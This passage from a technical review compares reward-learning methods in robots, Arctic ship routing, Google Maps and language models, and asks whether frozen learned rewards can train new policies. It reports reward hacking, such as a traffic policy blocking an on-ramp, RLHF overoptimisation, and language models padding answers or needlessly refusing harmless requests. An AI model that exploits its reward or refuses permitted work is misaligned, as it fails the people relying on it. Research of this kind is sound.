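Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had much better results in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. They also train their reward network to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. This training uses every transition the policy has experienced, not just the few in labelled clips. A linear layer on top then learns the preferences. Two actions with similar outcomes should therefore get similar rewards, even if people have judged only one of them.

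The researchers froze the rewards and trained new SAC policies on them. On a simulated two-legged walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the co-trained ones. On a four-legged robot, the new policies matched the co-trained ones with 200 comparisons and beat them with more. They also learned faster than policies trained on the ground-truth reward, which suggests that the learned reward was well shaped. When the rewards were learned without the prediction task, the new policies on the four-legged robot did worse than the co-trained ones, equally well or better, depending on the number of comparisons.

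The prediction task can't be the whole explanation, since some ordinary rewards survived as well. The experiments also differ in ways that affect coverage.

| Experiment | Reward networks | Source of the first clips | New policies compared with co-trained ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine Atari games | One | A policy that had imitated people | Much worse in three games, significantly better in none |
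| HalfCheetah | One | An untrained policy | Worse the longer the co-trained policy had trained |
| Walker, dynamics-aware | Average of three | A policy trained to explore | Usually slightly worse |
| Four-legged robot, dynamics-aware | Average of three | A policy trained to explore | Equal with 200 comparisons, better with more |

Metcalf and colleagues built on the PEBBLE algorithm, in which the policy first spends 9,000 steps seeking varied states without a task reward. McKinney and colleagues used a similar algorithm without this stage. Varied early clips and an ensemble are both plausible reasons for the better results, but the robots also differed, and no experiment changed these factors one at a time.

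### Repairing a hand-written reward

Another way to avoid gaps is to start with a reward that already covers every state. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a flawed reward written by a person and learn a correction g from comparisons:

r_new(s,a,s′) = r_written(s,a,s′) + g(s,a,s′).

In one task, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway. A policy that controls the self-driving cars learns to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the others down. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which here imitates human drivers. It then refits a correction to the written reward, using all the comparisons so far. Two penalties keep the correction small. One discourages changes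 where the written reward already ranked a pair of trajectories correctly. The other applies where it ranked a pair wrongly, and discourages raising the reward of the better trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.

This focuses the comparisons on behaviour that the current reward scores highly, where an exploit would appear. The method matched or beat every alternative on four tasks known for reward hacking, and new policies with different random seeds could reliably learn from the repaired rewards.

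Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic task and a pandemic lockdown task, but eventually got worse on a task that involved giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The repair had removed the exploits that policies found within the usual training time, but apparently not those that took longer to find. An episode on the insulin task also lasts 5,760 steps, compared with 300 for traffic and 192 for the pandemic, so small errors in the reward have more time to add up. A successful retraining test therefore doesn't guarantee good results from a longer run or a stronger optimiser.

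Their theory is similarly limited. If the best policy for the repaired reward stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy, under strong assumptions that include error-free labels and comparisons of every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies. It may not be the best possible policy, because the repair can stop once the learned policy beats the reference. The proof also doesn't cover other policies that score equally well on the repaired reward but haven't been compared with the reference.

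### Restarting language models from the base policy

Developers of language models use the same kind of reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a base policy on example answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result with a fixed reward model, called overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality improves for a time and then often gets worse.

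Repeating the whole cycle provides comparisons of the policy's newer answers, but doesn't determine where the next round of policy training should start. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three starting points over four rounds: the base policy, the previous round's final policy, and a point between the previous round's initial and final weights. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

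Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable approach. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With comparison data chosen the same way, the restarted policy improved in every round, even though its final version had trained for only one round's 6,000 steps, compared with 24,000 for the continuing policy.

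Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. A policy that almost always gives the same bad answer rarely produces a better one, so even an improved reward model has few good answers to reinforce. Starting from the intermediate point gave steady improvement on average but didn't recover the runs that had overoptimised badly.

RLHF usually penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model. The intermediate option measured this drift from each round's own starting point, which complicates the comparison because it allows the total drift to grow. The change of reference point probably mattered little, though, because the penalty was so weak that a drift of 200 nats of KL divergence reduced the reward by only 0.02.

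Unlike a randomly initialised robot policy, the restarted policy here can already write answers, so a restart removes bad habits with little downside. It also discards whatever the previous round learned, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that more rounds or larger reward models might let the intermediate option catch up. Larger reward models did help it considerably.

### Old comparisons and old reward models

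Wolf and colleagues also tested what to keep from earlier rounds. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a mixed sample of the same size, was less effective but still far better than stopping after one round. In the first round, the true reward became negative once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from the base policy, but after four rounds it stayed positive at that distance. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

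Keeping old reward models and averaging their outputs was less useful. With the small models, the average did about as well as the latest model alone. This is compatible with the two-room grid result because the ensembles were different. McKinney and colleagues' five networks were trained on resampled versions of one data set, so their outputs differed mainly where data were scarce. Wolf and colleagues' models came from different rounds, and the older ones had not been trained on the latest policy's tricks. If the newest model gives a trick −1 and three older ones give it +1, the average is +0.5, and the policy is still rewarded for using it.

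Taking the lowest score instead of the average would give −1 in this example. Both methods worked much better with the larger reward models, and by the fourth round their results were close to those from pooling all the comparisons. Pooling needs only one reward model during policy training, but training that model takes more compute each round.

The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model that would not change if someone trained a policy on it, collected new comparisons and refitted it. Known proofs of convergence assume that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this assumption, because a slight change in two scores can change which answer scores highest.

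### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model during policy training instead of between rounds. The policy solves mathematics problems, and the reward model scores each solution using a reference answer. After every policy update, the reward model learns to score a correct solution above an incorrect one.

The labels come from a program that extracts the final answer and checks it. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions that the program accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because of unusual formatting. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to identify correct solutions but not as the reward. To get incorrect solutions, they have another language model rewrite a correct one to end in a wrong answer.

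They report that this method beats training with either the checking program or a fixed reward model as the reward. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by only 0.54%. The experiments support updating the reward model to improve the policy trained alongside it, but they don't show whether the final reward model could be used to train a new policy.

The reference answers give Cooper an advantage over adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, since an answer's correctness doesn't depend on how good the policy has become. But Cooper's incorrect examples are rewritten correct solutions, not policy outputs that the reward model wrongly scored highly. If the policy found a way to get high rewards with wrong answers that looked nothing like these examples, the updates might not train the reward model to penalise it.

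## Evidence from ship routes, road routes and language models

In most simulated benchmarks, the expert is a policy that researchers trained on the ground-truth reward, so it is almost guaranteed to fit the theory's assumptions. Ship captains and drivers may not fit them, because they have different cargoes, habits and information, they make mistakes, and perhaps no single reward explains what they do. Testing the methods on recorded human behaviour therefore shows how well they work when the assumptions hold only roughly.

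Researchers have no ground-truth reward to score the result against, so they have to use a substitute, such as how well a model predicts held-out choices or whether a policy reaches its destination. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that held-out trips only test prediction for the same kind of travellers on the same network. To check whether a method has recovered the reward, researchers need an intervention, such as a new toll, or data generated from a known reward. The review finds little transport evidence from actual interventions.

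### Retraining on Arctic shipping rewards

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, ran a freeze-and-retrain test using data from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell, and the episode ends when the ship reaches its destination or after 512 steps. The reward can use 20 features, including sea ice, wind, the distance and direction to the destination, and the ship's characteristics.

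The researchers learned one reward, a weighted sum of the features, by maximum causal entropy, which solves the policy problem fully after each reward update. The other rewards were neural networks that trained alongside a PPO policy. The study uses the name AIRL for a variant that takes the discriminator's logit directly as the reward. This variant's discriminator doesn't include the policy's action probabilities, so it is closer to GAIL than to the AIRL of Fu and colleagues, which the study tests separately as "canonical AIRL". PEMIRL extends the variant with a learned description of each ship, inferred from three of the ship's voyages, to capture preferences that the features miss.

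The researchers froze each reward and trained new PPO policies on it for 200 rounds of 64 episodes. The table shows how often these policies reached the destination on voyages by ships not in the training data, averaged over three seeds and the last 40 rounds.

| Frozen reward | Reached the destination |
| --- | --- |
| Canonical AIRL, state-only part | 80.9% ± 6.1 |
| GAIL's discriminator | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
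| PEMIRL | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| AIRL variant | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| PEMIRL, original code | 35.0% ± 24.0 |
| Linear, maximum causal entropy | 17.5% (peak 38.5%) |
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |

PEMIRL's co-trained policy reached the destination only 4.2% of the time, less often than random moves, although it trained on 32,000 episodes and the new policies trained on 12,800. A reward can therefore be useful even when the policy trained alongside it performs poorly. The opposite happened in most of the robot experiments, where the co-trained policies did well and the retrained ones did worse.

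It isn't clear that restarting caused the improvement, because the new policy also trained on a frozen reward, while the old one's reward kept changing. Continuing to train the old policy on the frozen reward would have separated the two effects, but the study doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't report how often the other methods' co-trained policies arrived.

### Why GAIL's frozen discriminator was useful

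At the theoretical optimum of GAIL's training, its reward is constant and so cannot be used to train a new policy. In this comparison, GAIL's reward did about as well as PEMIRL's, most likely because training stopped far from that optimum.

At the junction from earlier sections, an ideal discriminator facing a 50/50 policy has a logit gap of ln 4, which is the gap a new policy needs to reproduce the expert's split. A discriminator trained against a poor policy can therefore provide a better reward for training a new policy than one trained against a good policy.

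In longer tasks, the ideal logit also contains the log ratio of how often the expert and the policy visit each state. The recorded ships always arrive, whereas PEMIRL's co-trained policy arrived in 4.2% of episodes, about one in 24. If visits to the cells around the destination differ by the same factor, those cells get a bonus of about ln 24 = 3.2, which would help a new policy reach the destination. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' frozen AMP discriminator, which did no better than leaving that reward out, had been trained against a policy that already imitated its data well.

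This explanation is untested for GAIL, because we don't know how good its co-trained policy was. To test it, one could freeze the discriminator at several points in a run and train new policies on each version. If the explanation is right, the reward should become less useful as the co-trained policy approaches the expert.

GAIL's reward is also always positive, which should encourage a ship to keep sailing and never arrive. The data preparation may have reduced this problem. It merged repeated cells, so the demonstrations never show a ship staying put, and a discriminator that takes actions as input can learn to give staying put a low score.

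### Why the fully re-solved reward did worst

New policies trained on the linear reward did worst, even though the procedure that produced it had the strongest theoretical guarantees. At their best, they reached the destination in 38.5% of episodes. They then learned to loiter in high-reward areas, and the rate fell to 17.5%.

One possible cause is the linear form, since a weighted sum may be too simple to describe how ice, distance and direction interact. On held-out voyages, the linear model assigned the captain's actual move a typical probability (geometric mean) of 17%, compared with 23% for the AIRL variant and 15% for a random choice.

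The way episodes end may have made this worse. A ship stops collecting reward when it arrives, so adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours staying at sea. Features that don't change during a voyage, such as the ship's size, add such a constant in the linear model. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that these features can't affect the model's policy because they add the same amount to every option, but that would be true only if all episodes were equally long. When the nine ship features were removed, the linear model's log-likelihood fell from −1.76 to −1.90 per decision, the same as for random moves. By the researchers' argument it should not have changed, so the constant seems to matter.

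Another possible cause is the change of solver. The reward was fitted with a solver that looks 512 steps ahead without discounting, but the new PPO policies used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Suppose a voyage takes 100 steps with a reward of −1 each, and waiting in a calm spot gives −0.5 per step.

| Solver | Cost of the voyage | Cost of waiting for 512 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting | 100 | 256 |
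| γ = 0.99 | 63 | 50 |

Without discounting, the ship should sail. With discounting, it should wait, even though the reward is the same.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The researchers also used the undiscounted solver to generate complete routes and compared them with the real ones using the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on one route lies from the other route. This distance was 46 km for the linear reward, 947 km for the AIRL variant and 1,030 km for PEMIRL. Each reward therefore worked better with the kind of solver used to learn it. However, the linear reward's example routes followed the right corridor without ending at the destination, so discounting can't be the only problem.

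The weight of the entropy bonus also fell from 1 to 0.01. This should have weakened the incentive to loiter, because the ship received less reward for each extra step of unpredictable sailing.

The result is therefore weak evidence against solving the policy problem fully. A fairer comparison would use both kinds of loop to learn the same neural reward and a matching solver to train the new policies.

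### What reaching the destination leaves out

Reaching the destination doesn't fully test whether a reward captures how captains navigate. The features include distance and direction to the destination, so a reward based only on getting closer might do well without accounting for ice. The study doesn't compare its results with a hand-written reward of this kind. The new policies' routes were also less direct than the real ones.

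Prediction accuracy would be a poor replacement for the retraining test. PEMIRL's original code predicted held-out moves better than any other reward-learning method in the study, but its frozen reward was unreliable. With one seed, new policies reached the destination only 9.3% of the time. Part of the problem may have been that the reward was hard to learn from, since its values had grown to around 1,000 in size and adding a shaping term raised the average arrival rate from 35% to 43%. The most accurate predictor in the study was an ordinary sequence model, which has no reward function.

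The researchers repeated the prediction comparison in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, but they ran the retraining test only in the Arctic and with one set of PPO settings. Ships also can't choose their speed in the simulation, even though their behaviour differed mainly in speed. PEMIRL's failure to improve on the AIRL variant therefore doesn't show that captains have no hidden preferences.

### A frozen reward in Google Maps

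*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a much larger system that people use. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips, using a road graph with about 200 million states. The reward for each road segment depends on features such as travel time and road type, plus an adjustable term for that segment. The model has 360 million parameters.

The system replans routes after every reward update. It first finds the highest-reward path to each destination, then refines the result with H steps of soft value iteration, the maximum-entropy calculation from the theory of full re-solves. The planner always takes the highest-reward path when H = 0 and becomes the full maximum-entropy method when H is unlimited.

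Some randomness in the planner clearly helped, but solving the inner-loop problem exactly did not improve on a limited H. With the largest reward model, the method with H = 0 exactly matched 46.8% of drivers' routes in nine test cities, compared with 49.9% for H = 1 and 50.1% for the full method. The researchers' own method, which limits H, matched 50.3%. Setting H to 10 also made training 70% faster than the full method.

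After training, Google freezes the reward, calculates it once for every segment and stores the results. Each user request starts a new search for the highest-reward path, with no trained policy to continue from. A frozen reward suits this task because the same segment scores work for every destination. A table of policies would need separate entries for each destination, which is about 200 million times as many entries.

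Replacing a partly random planner with one that returns the single best path does little harm here, because the route with the highest reward is also the most likely one. The road graph is deterministic and the rewards are undiscounted, so the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability proportional to exp(total reward).

The system also prevents loitering. No segment can have a positive reward, and the reward at the destination is zero, so driving in circles can't score higher than arriving. With this restriction, a linear reward matched 45.5% of routes in the test cities, compared with 42.7% for Google's existing method. A linear reward can therefore work when extra steps can't increase the total, so the linear form alone is a less convincing explanation for the Arctic failure.

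Negative rewards aren't always enough during training, because the full maximum-entropy method also weighs the number of possible routes. If every junction has two exits, each extra step doubles the number of routes. The penalty per step must then exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), or long detours become more likely than arriving. The researchers prove a general version of this condition, and they saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero.

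### The reported gains in Google Maps

The existing method chose the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the learned reward raised the share of exactly matched routes from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%.

Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, also reports a gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers and calls it global, but the technical paper's two-wheeler data cover only the nine test cities. Barnes reports improvements in live experiments with users too, but gives no numbers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, which covers research up to August 2026, still cites the 2023 paper as its large-scale industrial case.

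Some of the improvement came from correcting the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers used the road anyway. The model learned a large positive correction for that segment.

The trips came from people using navigation, and some were presumably following Google's existing suggestions. The training and test trips came from the same two weeks, so the results are weak evidence of how drivers would respond to a major change. A reward trained in one region did worse in others, and its terms for individual road segments can't apply to a road that doesn't exist yet.

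### Reconstructing a language model's reward

With language models, researchers can study complex behaviour when the reward is known. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback as the expert. They knew which reward model had been used to train it, but didn't give their method this information. Because the expert was itself a trained policy, the experiment doesn't test whether the method can learn directly from people.

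For each prompt, the method collects one answer from the expert and four from the initial model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A reward network learns to pick out the expert's answer. Its ideal output is

R(x,τ) = log(π_E(τ|x) / π₀(τ|x)) + constant,

where x is the prompt, τ is the answer, π₀ is the initial model and the constant can differ between prompts.

This looks like GAIL's logit, but the comparison is with a model that never changes, so the reward doesn't fade as a new policy improves. If the initial model gives a certain answer 50% of the time and the expert gives it 80% of the time, the reward gap between that answer and the alternative is ln 4. Training the initial model on this reward, with a penalty of weight 1 for drifting from its starting point, raises the answer's probability to the expert's 80%.

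Beigi and colleagues froze the reward and trained the initial model on it with PPO. They repeated the experiment with five reward models as the hidden ground truth. The table shows the averages and includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward network.

| Model | Ground-truth reward | Preferred over the expert's answers | KL divergence from the expert |
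| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial model | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Expert | 4.55 | 50.0% | 0 |

GPT-4 judged the preferences, and 50% means it had no overall preference. The researchers write that the new policies recover 96–99% of the expert's gains, but the averages give (4.41 − 2.15) / (4.55 − 2.15) = 94%. By KL divergence, the new policies closed only about half the distance to the expert, so they were less similar to it than one might expect from their reward scores.

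This is still good evidence that a frozen reward can train a policy that wasn't used to learn it. The new policy started from the same initial model that generated the comparison answers, so the data covered its early behaviour well. A randomly initialised robot policy doesn't have this advantage. DPO did slightly better, so someone who only wants to imitate the expert doesn't need to reconstruct the reward.

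The reward is useful for finding and repairing faults. The researchers split it into thousands of simpler features and identified those that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking, such as padding or needless refusals. They penalised these features and continued training the expert. In one version, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. They didn't train the initial model on the repaired reward, so we don't know whether restarting would have removed these behaviours more thoroughly.

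### Learning a reward for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. The demonstrations are worked solutions to mathematics, medical and general knowledge problems, some written by people and others by language models. The method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to recognise good reasoning and uses the critic's logit as the reward.

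R-AIRL differs from GAIL in how it labels the policy's solutions. It labels a solution as good if the final answer matches the expert's, whether the policy or the expert wrote it. Bad examples include the policy's wrong answers and expert solutions with deliberately added errors. Good and bad examples therefore remain distinct even when the policy becomes as good as the expert. In a test with a smaller model on school mathematics, accuracy was 31% without this labelling rule and 56% with it. The rule accounts for much of the method's success, and it works best for problems whose answers are easy to compare.

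Several measures stabilise training. The critic trains for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn, then makes three updates for every policy update. It trains on a mixture of solutions from the 50 most recent batches, and the method limits the size of the rewards. The limit on rewards seems to matter least, since accuracy without one was 58%, equal to the best result with one.

The critic can score a solution only at the end, once every 15 tokens (short pieces of text), or at every token. Scoring every token gives more detailed feedback but can make training unstable. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy when the critic scored only the end and 38.4% when it scored every token. Supervised training on the same demonstrations reached 70.1%. R-AIRL beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but this count uses the best of its three scoring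 options in each case, which favors R-AIRL.

The study then reused the frozen critic to choose the best of 16 solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, came from the critic whose co-trained policy had done badly. As with PEMIRL, the reward was useful even though the policy trained with it was poor. Critics trained with two other models also improved the selection of solutions from Qwen2.5-7B in all 18 combinations tested.

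Choosing among 16 solutions is a much easier test for the critic than training a new policy. It can move the distribution of answers by at most ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.8 nats of KL divergence. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the true reward became negative only after the policy had drifted about 200 nats. A critic might therefore rank ordinary solutions well and still reward strange ones that only a long training run would find. The study doesn't report training a new policy on the frozen critic.

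### What each design tests

| Study | Policy during reward learning | Use of the frozen reward | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arctic shipping, neural rewards | Continues after each update | Trains a random policy | Reaching the destination |
| Google Maps | Planned again after each update | Plans a route for each request | Matching the driver's route |
| IR³ | No new policy trains | Trains the initial model | Known reward and GPT-4's preferences |
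| Reasoning rewards | Continues after each update | Chooses among finished solutions | Correct answers |

The Arctic study and IR³ come closest to the freeze-and-retrain test, but they start from very different policies. The ship policy starts out random and has to learn how to reach the destination, while the initial language model can already write sensible answers. IR³'s better results therefore don't show that its method would learn a better reward for ships. Google Maps doesn't have this problem because it uses an exact search, which doesn't learn from experience and so can't get stuck in behavior learned under an earlier reward.

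None of the four studies compares continuing to train the old policy with training a new one on the same frozen reward. The Arctic simulation would suit this comparison because PEMIRL's co-trained policy performed so poorly there. If that policy also reached the destination about 59% of the time after 200 more rounds on the frozen reward, freezing the reward would explain the improvement. If it stayed near 4%, the old policy itself would be the obstacle.
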